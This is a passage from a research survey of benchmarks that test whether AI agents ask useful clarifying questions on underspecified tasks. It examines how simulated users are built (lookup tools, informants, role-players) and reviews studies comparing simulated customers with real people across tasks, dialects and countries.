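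In the planning puzzles, the model has to find the shortest way to stack blocks, with part of the starting arrangement hidden. A hidden detail counts as a gap only if it changes the shortest plan. Otherwise, the right choice is "No questions needed", which also follows from the value-of-information rule.

To make the math puzzles, Li and colleagues hired 21 annotators to turn school word problems into equations, with three annotators per problem. They threw out problems that an annotator found ambiguous or answered differently from the published solution, and used a program to check that the equations gave the right answer. They then withheld one value needed to solve each problem.

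The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The best of them chose a correct question for more than 90% of the math word problems, but none reached 50% on logic or planning. A simple search program found a correct question for nearly all the logic puzzles and 94% of the planning ones.

To test whether the models chose bad questions because they couldn't solve the puzzles, Li and colleagues rescored each model on only the puzzles it could solve with a missing fact restored. Most planning scores rose by several points, while the logic scores barely changed. They take this as a sign that choosing a question requires more than the ability to solve the puzzle. The logic scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the answer to a complete logic puzzle is either true or false and could be guessed, and one correct answer to any complete version was enough for a puzzle to count as solvable.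 Nearly all of the 1,150 puzzles passed, so the two logic scores cover almost the same set.

This kind of proof requires designers to write down the whole task as rules and values. They can do that for the problem about Janet's eggs, but nobody can write down everything in an office worker's files that might hint at who "the team" is. An agent can also often search folders for the missing fact, which a model solving a puzzle can't do.

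### Gaps that people write or check

Researchers usually rely on human judgment instead of a proof. Trinh and colleagues created the gaps in their tasks by hand. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They used a language model to remove details from research questions. Two of the researchers then each read half the resulting variants, checking that the chosen detail was gone, that everything else was still there and that the question read naturally. They revised 6% of the variants to make them more natural and 8% because the technical terms were still too recognizable.

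A reader would notice an instruction to keep cell values in their cells, but it is much harder to tell by reading whether an omission will matter. One of Wen and colleagues' questions was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out, the agent's answer shifted toward bleeding from the lungs, and its score for covering what the user wanted fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Another question was about how a drug works in "moderate-to-severe" eczema. Without those words, the answer covered the same points and still got full marks. Both shortened questions read naturally, but only the first is missing a detail worth asking about.

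Designers can also start with a vague request and then write a detailed specification for it. *Asuka-Bench* (2026) gives the agent a vague request, such as one for a shopping website with a product list, a cart and user accounts. The program that checks the website uses a detailed specification that the agent never sees. This avoids the odd sentences that deletion can leave behind, but the specification is only one of many that would fit the request, so an agent can lose points for a reasonable website.

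### Do artificial gaps resemble real ones?

Vijayvargiya and colleagues made their incomplete software tasks from 500 GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) that human reviewers had already judged complete. The researchers told GPT-4o to summarize each issue so that a coding agent would understand the general problem but could not solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the words in the original issue and 9% of the names and other specific items it mentioned.

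Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared these summaries with issues that reviewers had marked as incomplete in their original form. The real issues contained more code, error messages, file names, links and half-finished sentences, and more information about how to reproduce the problem. One, for example, includes the names of the functions and the command setting involved in a bug. Some real issues are as bare as the summaries, including one that contains little more than a statement that a certain kind of function needs ASCII printing. On average, though, the summaries leave out more, so they probably reduce performance more than a typical vague issue would.

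The researchers still had good reason to avoid real incomplete issues, because nobody had written complete versions of them. Without a complete version, a simulated user lacks the information to answer the agent's questions, and researchers can't measure how much the missing details hurt the agent's performance.

Even a vague GitHub issue differs from a request to an agent, because people write issues for other programmers and usually follow a template. In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2025) rewrote formal issues as the kind of request a developer would type, using Microsoft's records of how developers talk to a popular chat-based coding agent. They concluded that the original wording overstated some models' abilities by more than 50% on public benchmarks and by roughly 10% to 16% on a private one. Models may have seen the public issues during training, which could explain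 some of the gap. Because the rewriting changed both style and content, the drop in measured performance can't be attributed to either one alone.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the style and content of the first requests from 718 real sessions between developers and coding agents with those of 1,229 benchmark issues. Of the real requests, 88% stated only the problem or the feature wanted, sometimes with incidental details such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark issues were that sparse. Tone also differed, with 87% of the real requests casual and 94% of the benchmark issues formal. Length was a less reliable difference, since the real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 of the benchmark with the shortest issues.

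Kim and colleagues then sorted the sentences of 381 benchmark issues by the kind of information they contained, so that they could remove one kind at a time. They made the issues match the real requests in style and mix of information, and tested seven models, none of them among the strongest available. Success rates fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, or 6.4 on average. The ranking changed slightly, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second, only half a point ahead of the third-placed model.

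In further tests on four of the models, changing the style while keeping the information the same made no significant difference. Removing the incidental details, system description and reproduction steps from bug reports lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Also removing the description of the expected behavior lowered it by another 8 points. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered success by 3.4 points on average, although the effect was clear for only one of the four models.

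These figures measure the criticality that LHAW's model has to estimate. They also suggest that removing a lot of text may do less harm than removing a single sentence about the desired behavior. Some of the harm may come from the benchmark's scoring. Its tests come from the project developers' own fix for the issue, so an agent that chooses a different but reasonable behavior can fail. The study also covers only the first message of each session, and a developer may supply more detail later.

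Wen and colleagues studied what people add to a question when the first answer disappoints them. For two weeks, three junior researchers asked DR Tulu, a deep research agent, questions from their own work, rewriting each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Wen and colleagues sorted the missing information into three types, and 21% of the 176 first questions lacked more than one type.

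| Missing from the first question | Share of the 176 | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 45% | Time period, place, population |
| Terminology | 37% | The precise name of a species or a class of drugs |
| Preferences | 33% | Criteria for judging, comparisons wanted, format |

Wen and colleagues used these types to decide which details to remove from benchmark questions. To test whether the resulting questions looked real, they applied the same rewriting to the researchers' final questions, which produced 486 variants. They paired each variant with the first question the researcher had typed and asked GPT-4o which of the two a person had written. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

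That is encouraging but limited evidence. With 486 pairs, chance alone would rarely produce 58%, so GPT-4o probably detected some difference. A newer model or a human reader might detect more. The test also measures only whether the questions look alike, and two questions can look alike while missing quite different things. All the real questions came from three people, and only from cases where they saw that the first answer was unsatisfactory, so the data would not include omissions that nobody noticed.

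A researcher who first asks about "a fungus" and later names the species may have left the name out because it seemed unimportant, or may have learned it from the agent's first answer. In the second case, the researcher couldn't have answered if the agent had asked "Which species?" at the start. When designers remove the name from a complete question, they simulate only the first case, in which the user knows the name but didn't mention it.

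## How are users with hidden preferences simulated?

When researchers remove a detail from an instruction, someone has to supply it if the agent asks. People are slow and expensive, and their answers vary, so most tests use a simulated user, usually a language model told what it knows and how to behave. Some designs give that model much more freedom than others, and the same agent can do well under one design and badly under another.

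### Three designs and one question

The most constrained simulated user is a lookup tool. Designers store each missing fact separately, with examples of questions that should make the tool reveal it. In HiL-Bench (Trinh et al.), a language model compares the agent's question with the stored facts. If the question matches one, the tool returns that fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

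An informant is a language model that has the full original instruction and may answer only from it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues built one for their bug-fixing tasks and also gave it the locations of the files that needed changing. An informant writes its own replies, so it can handle unanticipated questions, but it has to decide how much to tell the agent.

A role-player has an identity, a goal and a manner as well as the facts. It opens the conversation with a request and reveals its preferences over several turns. It may also correct the agent or add requirements.

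| | Lookup tool | Informant | Role-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | Separate facts, each with sample questions | The full instruction | A goal, preferences and a personality |
| What it may volunteer | Nothing | Nothing, if it follows its prompt | Requests, corrections, hints |
| Reply to a vague question | A fixed refusal | Anything from one detail to the whole instruction | A partial answer, or a demand to be specific |
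| Reply to an irrelevant question | The same refusal | "I don't know" | "Your call", or small talk |

All three designs normally score the finished work with an automatic check, such as software tests, so the simulated user's opinion of the agent doesn't affect the score.

Suppose a user wants the newer draft of a report sent to the finance group, but tells the agent only to "send the report to the team". The agent finds two drafts and three groups, then asks, "Is there anything I should know before I send this?" A lookup tool returns "irrelevant question", because the question isn't specifically about the draft or the group. An informant might reply, "Use the newer draft and send it to finance." A role-player might say, "Just not the one with the old sales figures." The agent could then identify the right draft by opening both, but it still wouldn't know which group to send it to.

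If the agent then guesses anything it still doesn't know, it sends the right draft to the right group one time in six with the lookup tool, one time in three with the role-player and every time with the informant. An agent that asked "Which draft?" and "Which group?" would learn both facts under all three designs. The choice of simulated user matters most for agents that ask broad questions, and it can change which of two agents looks better.

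### A customer with a script

Much current practice comes from τ-bench, in which Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customers of an online shop in 115 tasks and of an airline in 50. The agent can look up and change orders or reservations, and must follow a written company policy. GPT-4 plays each customer from an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know what each would save. She is in debt, sad and "very brief". The customer sees the agent's messages but not its database queries, and decides when the conversation is over.

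A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer asked for. For Mei Davis, the only change to the database should be the return of the bottle, and the messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The program doesn't check how the agent reached the result, so an agent that breaks the policy by returning an item without the customer's explicit consent can still pass.

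This check works only if each hidden instruction leads to a single correct outcome. If the instruction didn't specify a payment method, the customer might choose one card in the first run and another in the second, and the agent would fail one of the runs even if it made no mistake. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each task, looked for ambiguities in the conversation, and rewrote the instruction until they found none. So the simulated customers know exactly what they want, even when many real customers would be undecided.

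GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models that Yao and colleagues tested, completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the shop tasks. Yao and colleagues examined 40 failures and traced 36 to the agent and four to mistakes in the customer's instruction, which they fixed. The customer could also contribute to the agent's failures. In one conversation, the agent recommended the wrong lamp and the customer accepted it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues point out that real customers make mistakes like this too and that agents have to cope with them.

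According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, some tasks in the original are still impossible to solve or have more than one possible outcome, even after later revisions.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made the simulated customer more reliable by reducing how much it had to make up. It added phone-support tasks in which the customer has a mock phone, with tools to read its status and change its settings. When the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the customer can check the phone instead of inventing an answer. The customer's error rate was 16% in these tasks, compared with 40% in the shop tasks, and its critical error rate was 6%, compared with 12%.

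### Travelers who answer in hints

The customers in τ-bench state their preferences plainly when they come up. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes preferences harder to learn. Its simulated user, played by GPT-4o, is planning a trip and at first says only where and when they are going and what they need to book, such as a flight and a hotel. The benchmark has 82 possible preferences and about 900 indirect ways to express them. For example, a traveler who wants a direct flight might mention having a tightly packed schedule.

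UserBench simulates a traveler who converses with the agent but follows set rules about when to reveal preferences. GPT-4o sorts each of the agent's messages into one of four types. If the agent asks a specific question about something the traveler cares about, the traveler hints at that preference. If the question is specific but the traveler has no such preference, a fixed reply says so. A vague question, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?", gets a fixed reply asking the agent to be more specific. Any other message gets a neutral response. If the agent goes three turns in a row without eliciting a preference, the traveler volunteers one chosen at random.

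The agent searches a mock database and recommends an option for each item. It scores 1 for the cheapest option that satisfies every preference, 0.8 for either of two others that do, and 0 for the rest. Qian and colleagues tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on more than 400 trips. Claude Sonnet 4 discovered the most preferences by asking, but only 26% of them. GPT-4o discovered 24% and had the highest score, 0.33.

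When agents could recommend several options for each item, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although the share of preferences it had learned, including volunteered ones, fell from 27% to 15%. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains to guessing. Each search returns three suitable options, ten unsuitable ones and five that are absurd or irrelevant, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. An agent that ignored those five and picked at random from the rest would be right 23% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's single recommendations. The final score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the traveler, and the share of preferences it discovered by asking is better evidence.

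That share also depends on the rule about vague questions. If asked about car preferences, a real traveler would probably say something like "an automatic, and nothing too big". In UserBench the agent gets nothing for this question, so it has to think of each feature the traveler might care about and ask about it separately.

### Coding tasks as conversations

Two benchmarks from June 2026 turn existing coding tasks into conversations. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) starts from the same 500 GitHub issues that Vijayvargiya and colleagues used, but replaces each one with a short opening message based on its title. A language model wrote the messages and removed details that would let an agent skip the conversation. The researchers then reviewed all the messages and edited 13% of them.

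Llama 3.3 70B plays the user. It receives the full issue and one of five personas, but never the solution or the tests. It is prompted to withhold information the agent hasn't asked for, admit when the issue doesn't contain an answer, and copy error messages exactly. It can't run code and must not claim to have done so. If the agent sends a long list of questions, it may answer only some of them. Before sending each reply, the model checks its draft against a list of possible violations and rewrites it if necessary. Human reviewers found no faults in 97.5% of conversations with this check and 82.5% without it.

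King and Flanigan tested each model in three harnesses: the standard open-source OpenHands, a version that encourages the agent to interact with the user, and their own, which has the agent list the details it doesn't know and ask about them. In plain OpenHands, GPT-5 fixed 47.5% of the issues and the smaller GPT-5-mini fixed 34.3%. The two models performed about equally in the other harnesses, fixing about 54% in the second and 58% in the third. GPT-5-mini had averaged only 2.1 turns with the user per task in plain OpenHands, compared with GPT-5's 12.2, and it improved greatly once the harness prompted it to ask.

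GPT-5 sometimes asked too many questions. In one conversation about a simple bug, it sent a long list and the user answered two. GPT-5 didn't repeat an important question that the user had skipped, and it wrote the wrong fix. King and Flanigan conclude that better coding models are not always better at dialogue. But their main results cover only the conversational version of the tasks, so they don't show how the same models would rank with complete instructions.

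In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on 75 tasks. They based their simulated user on records of real coding sessions, in which the most common type of user was a senior developer who writes short, casual messages and is fussy about details. The simulated user opens with a vague request, approves almost any reasonable plan and lets the agent start building. It then looks through the agent's files and raises one problem at a time. When an agent asks about something the specification doesn't cover, the user leaves the decision to the agent. Before approving the work, the user is supposed to make sure that every requirement visible from outside the code has come up. The agent's success depends only on the original tests, regardless of whether the user approved the work.

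The table gives the share of tasks each model solved with complete instructions and in conversation with each of two models playing the user.

| Agent's model | Complete instructions | Opus 4.7 as user | GPT-5.5 as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 14.7% |
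| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 17.6% |

The models rank differently in conversation than with complete instructions, but the evidence for any particular change of place is weak. Averaged over both simulated users, Sonnet 4.6 rises from last place to third, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 26% and overlaps heavily with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. The top two models also swap places depending on which model plays the user. The evidence is clearer that the leaders' advantage shrinks in conversation. With complete instructions, they solved about half the tasks and the others solved 21% to 29%. In conversation, they averaged about 26% and the others 15% to 19%.

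The fussy persona explains only part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated a neutral user that gave the requirements when asked. With Opus 4.7 playing that user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29.3% of the tasks. This was far below their scores with complete instructions and only 4 to 7 points above those with the fussy user.

These scores are weak evidence of whether agents ask too few questions. The simulated user dislikes long rounds of questions and reveals most requirements as corrections, so an agent has to revise its work repeatedly without losing track of earlier requests. When Raghavendra and colleagues classified the causes of failed runs, technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. In another 12%, the simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement. One such run failed because the tests called a function without a list of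 allowed websites and expected it to use a built-in list, which the user had never asked for.

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated user more closely on a real person. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions and linked each of the original user's follow-up messages to the situation that prompted it. The simulated user speaks only when the new agent gets into a similar situation, so an agent that avoids the original mistake never receives the complaint about it. They count corrections separately from success, and found that stronger agents generally needed fewer corrections. *SWE-Journey* (2026) addresses another limit of SWE-Interact, its reliance on a single type of developer, by using four personas taken from real coding sessions.

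### Repeatable tests and realistic users

A lookup tool makes a test easy to repeat, because the same question should get the same answer next year. Trinh and colleagues run theirs on an open model whose weights won't change, whereas a company can alter or withdraw a model it hosts. But the tool answers every unexpected question with "irrelevant question", which would be strange from a real coworker, and an agent can lose credit for a sensible question that the designers didn't foresee.

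A model playing the user can respond to whatever the agent does, but its choices then affect the agent's score. In SWE-Interact, Opus 4.8's solve rate was 8 percentage points higher when GPT-5.5 played the user than when Opus 4.7 did. GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's files four to five times as often and gave more detailed criticism. The effect was smaller in *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use everyday apps, where GPT-5.5's scores had a standard deviation of only about 2 points across the models used to simulate the user. Simulated users that respond freely can still be unrealistic. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the customer's place in τ-bench and found the simulated customers too cooperative.

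An informant or role-player has the whole answer in its prompt and may leak it, which raises the agent's score even if its questions are no better. In an example from SWE-Interact, the neutral user put the full specification in its opening message, so the agent had almost nothing left to discover. Some informants leak by design. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' informant will say which files need changing, which many people who report a bug wouldn't know.

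A simulated user can also withhold too much. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which tests agents on hospital databases, lists the errors that forced the researchers to rerun conversations. In 42% of these cases the simulated user left out a condition, and in another 20% it ended the conversation before giving all the necessary information. Errors of style, such as revealing every goal at once, made up 15%.

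A simulated user who invents facts can make a task impossible. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later member of the τ-bench family, two annotators checked 194 conversations and found four with user errors serious enough to make a correct agent fail. Such errors include making up details when the agent tries to verify the customer's identity. Long conversations increase the risk, since *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) found that τ-bench's simulated customers typically strayed from their instructions late in the conversation.

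Published error rates are hard to compare because some are per reply and others are per conversation. Reviewers of AppWorld-UL judged 4 of 312 replies (1.3%) wrong. In *COMPASS* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, 4% of 198 replies had errors in what the user revealed. If errors were independent, a ten-reply conversation would have a 12% chance of at least one error at the lower rate and a 34% chance at the higher. In practice, errors can cluster. Without the extra check, King and Flanigan's simulated user made errors in 16% of its replies but only 17.5% of its conversations, so a few conversations must have contained most of the errors.

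An agent's success does not prove that the simulated user behaved properly. *ARGUS* (2026) describes conversations in which the final database was correct only because the user took a shortcut, such as disclosing information it should have withheld. With Qwen3-32B as the user, up to 64.7% of flawed conversations still counted as successes.

Checks designed for simulated users also miss some faults. In an experiment in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), researchers deliberately made simulated users give one agent more favorable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three evaluation suites they tried detected the favoritism.

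## Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users can supply the facts a task leaves out, so that every agent has access to the same answers. Researchers can check this by reading the conversations. Some researchers also use simulated users to predict how well an agent will do with people, and they can check those predictions only by having people take the simulated user's place.

In LHAW, Pu and colleagues controlled what the simulated user could tell the agent. They told it to answer only questions about the details they had removed and to leave everything else to the agent's best judgment. If an agent succeeds more often when it can question this user, it can evidently get missing details from a willing source and use them. That holds even if no real person would answer the same way. But the agent might not do as well with the person who wrote the request.

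### Following instructions and resembling people

A simulated user is useful only if it follows its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested how well seven models did this when playing customers in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote roughly six criteria based on the customer's instructions, then graded the conversations against them. A simulated customer passed only if it met every criterion. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 86% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 60%. The agent's success rate ranged from 64% to 80%, depending on which model played the customer.

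The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it, which the instructions forbid. One customer with a phone problem opened the conversation with a name and phone number. These disclosures hardly affected the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer volunteered information. An agent can therefore appear to ask less because the simulated user says more, even if its success rate hardly changes.

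In 24% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer broke its instructions in some way. The true figure may be higher, because a separate automated check found 54 phone-support conversations in which the customer skipped a necessary action, and 23 of these had met every criterion.

Jain and Sandhu point out that they measure obedience to instructions, not realism. A simulated customer who gives the right order number whenever the agent asks for it gets full marks, but a real customer may not have the number.

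### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 of τ-bench's original shop and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task. Each person read the customer's instructions, chatted with the agent, GPT-5.2, and then rated it. The researchers also had 31 models play the same customers with the same agent. The table shows some differences in how people and models wrote. UserLM-8B is a small model trained to imitate users.

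| Measure | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o 1.0% |
| Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | GPT-4o 49.0% |
| Email addresses, order numbers and similar identifiers per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8B 4.8 |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o 14.6%, UserLM-8B 3.0% |
| Messages that express certainty | 1.0% | UserLM-8B 10.6% |
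| Messages that suggest a different approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o 19.1% |

The simulated customers also tended to give information sooner. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. GPT-4o gave the name and ZIP code in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an error, answered "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order, and took eight turns. In a separate comparison on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people.

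When simulating users, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even when its instructions were clear, while UserLM-8B did so less than half as often as people. Human and simulated customers both rarely asked the agent what it meant. In the 50-task comparison, people did so in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that people push back when an agent makes a mistake, while simulated customers politely try something else. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The person replied "No" and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologized, asked for help finding the right one and told the agent to go ahead with another request in the meantime. The statistics behind this conclusion are weaker than the example because they count words and phrases throughout a conversation, not just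 after the agent makes a mistake. In the 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini also suggested a different approach less often than people did (8% of messages against 12%), whereas GPT-4o did so more often.

To compare models overall, the researchers average six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe behavior, one compares the agent's success rates and one compares ratings of the agent. For a behavior with rate M for the model and H for people, the score is

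2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. Different groups of people averaged 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The gap is widest for communication style, where the best score was 61, compared with 87 for people, but style probably matters least in a test of clarifying questions. The best score for how customers gave information was 89, compared with 98 for people.

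### Effects on success and on ratings

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time, and Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode". It did worse with the four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following their instructions for playing the customer. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent.

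A lower success rate is therefore not a sign that a simulated user is more realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites earlier work in which assistants looked considerably worse when the simulated users were models trained on real users' messages. Some of that drop may come from realistic behavior and some from simulated users that can't keep to their task.

Simulated users that resemble people in conversation don't necessarily predict success rates well, either. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compared success rates at each level. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, the rates differed from those with people by about 8 points on average, no more than they differed between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had a higher overall score for resembling people, 74 compared with Claude's 60, but success rates with it as the customer were off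 by 17 points.

Simulated users were also poor at rating the agent. GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations. On average, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A simulated user's statement that an agent's questions were "about right" is therefore weak evidence that people would agree.

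The results of the benchmark's automatic check also differed from people's judgments. People judged the agent successful in 71% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People may sometimes have been wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may not know that the agent changed the wrong order. But a conversation can also fail the check when its result is acceptable.

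Telling the model to act more like a person made it a worse stand-in overall in one test. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, show uncertainty, push back and get frustrated. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and its overall score fell from 71 to 65. The agent's success rates with the simulated user also matched those with people less closely. Zhou and colleagues tried only one prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

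The human participants also differed from real customers. They were acting out someone else's request and had nothing at stake if it failed. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen out sessions in which participants hadn't followed the instructions well enough, which probably removed some of the mistakes that real customers make. The gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be larger than the one they measured.

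### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and divided the Americans by dialect and age. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people. Each person attempted four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

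Before involving people, the researchers tested how much the model playing the customer affects the agent's success rate. Across all 115 shop tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If two research groups use different models as the user, a 9-point difference could reverse many comparisons between agents.

They then ran GPT-4o as both customer and agent five times on each task and chose three tasks at each level of success, from no successful runs to five. The average simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50%. With the American participants it was 45.2%, but the averages were close partly because larger errors in opposite directions had partly canceled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks that always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those that succeeded in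 60% of simulated runs. The average error across the six levels was 15 percentage points.

Some of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way the researchers chose them. A task on which the agent would succeed 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some "0%" tasks must be easier than they look. A sixth simulated run would have shown some successes too. This selection effect can't explain the result on the moderate tasks. Chance would tend to move their success rate toward the 68% average for all the shop tasks, but with people it moved the other way. With only three tasks at each level, though, one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

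The simulated customers were the worst match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants. The table covers people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country. The last column gives the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with each group.

| Group | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
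|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Success rates did not differ significantly among the countries, but they did between the two American dialects, and that gap grew with age. Among people 55 and over, the agent succeeded with 52% of speakers of Standard American English and 33% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second group had only 22 people. The researchers recruited White speakers of the first dialect and Black speakers of the second, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

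Seshadri and colleagues also changed the simulated customer's instructions. Asking it to be less polite improved the match for Indian participants and for speakers of African American Vernacular English, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 8 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 9 points. A simulated user adjusted to fit one group may therefore not fit another.

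The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was at fault.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who looked only at the failures with simulated users would conclude that the agent mostly needs to carry out instructions more accurately. The failures with people suggest that it needs to get better at handling customers who misunderstand what it asks or do only part of it.

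### Shoppers with their own preferences

The customers in τ-bench have scripted wishes, whether a person or a model plays them. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (Sun, Lu et al., 2025) gave people more freedom. Forty people used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to choose two products each, such as a monitor for under $400 and an outfit for a summer wedding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then did the same tasks as a "digital twin" of each shopper, using a profile of that person's background, personality and shopping habits.

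The conversations were about equally long, at 1.9 messages per session for people and 2.1 for the twins. But a twin chose the same product as its human counterpart in only 1.3% of cases. The twins looked at more of the recommended products and clicked more of Rufus's suggested follow-up questions. They also rarely complained, while people mentioned frustrations such as being shown clothes for the wrong gender.

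The 1.3% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, which the study doesn't provide. Amazon sells a great many monitors, and the same person might well choose a different one a week later. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about simulating users from descriptions alone. A model can repeat a written preference when asked, but it may not be able to work out what a person would want from only a description of them.

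### What this means for tests of clarifying questions

In most tests of underspecified tasks, the simulated user knows the missing detail, understands the question and answers truthfully. The value-of-information rule introduced earlier makes the same assumption, that an answer settles the matter. Suppose instead that a reply settles it only with probability r, and that otherwise the agent falls back on its best guess. The agent should then ask when

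r × (1 − p) × L > c

where p is again the chance that the best guess is right, L the loss from a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. In the salary report example, with L at 30 points and c at 2, an agent that is 90% sure of the group should ask if replies always settle the matter. If they do so only 60% of the time, the question is worth 1.8 points and the agent should go ahead without asking. A test whose simulated user always has the answer will count the question as a good one in both cases.

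People may leave a question unsettled because they don't know the answer, like the human shopper who couldn't identify an order. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* gives another example, from a comparison of simulated users with real sessions in which people asked agents to build things. One person wanted a program that draws an aiming mark on the screen during a video game, and complained that it was "just like not updating". The simulated version of this person named the faulty line of code and said how to fix it. The model simulating the user included code in its messages at about 3.5 times the rate of real users. An agent that asks such a simulated user a technical question will often get a useful reply, but might get nothing from the real person.

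People may also misread a question or answer only part of it. The high share of failures that Seshadri and colleagues traced to human customers suggests this is common, although they don't report how many of those failures began with a question from the agent. If the simulated user never misunderstands, an agent that checks its understanding before acting gets little credit for it.

Changes of mind are harder to study because both experiments with τ-bench gave participants a fixed goal. A person who says "the newer draft" may prefer the older one after seeing both, and a benchmark that accepts only one result can't account for that change.

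Impatience affects how many questions a person will tolerate as well as how useful their answers are. A person who writes "Wrong reservation" twice has told the agent that it made a mistake, but not what to do instead. If a simulated user gives every question a full and friendly reply, an agent that asks ten questions can do as well as one that asks two. A real person might give shorter answers to the last few questions or stop replying.

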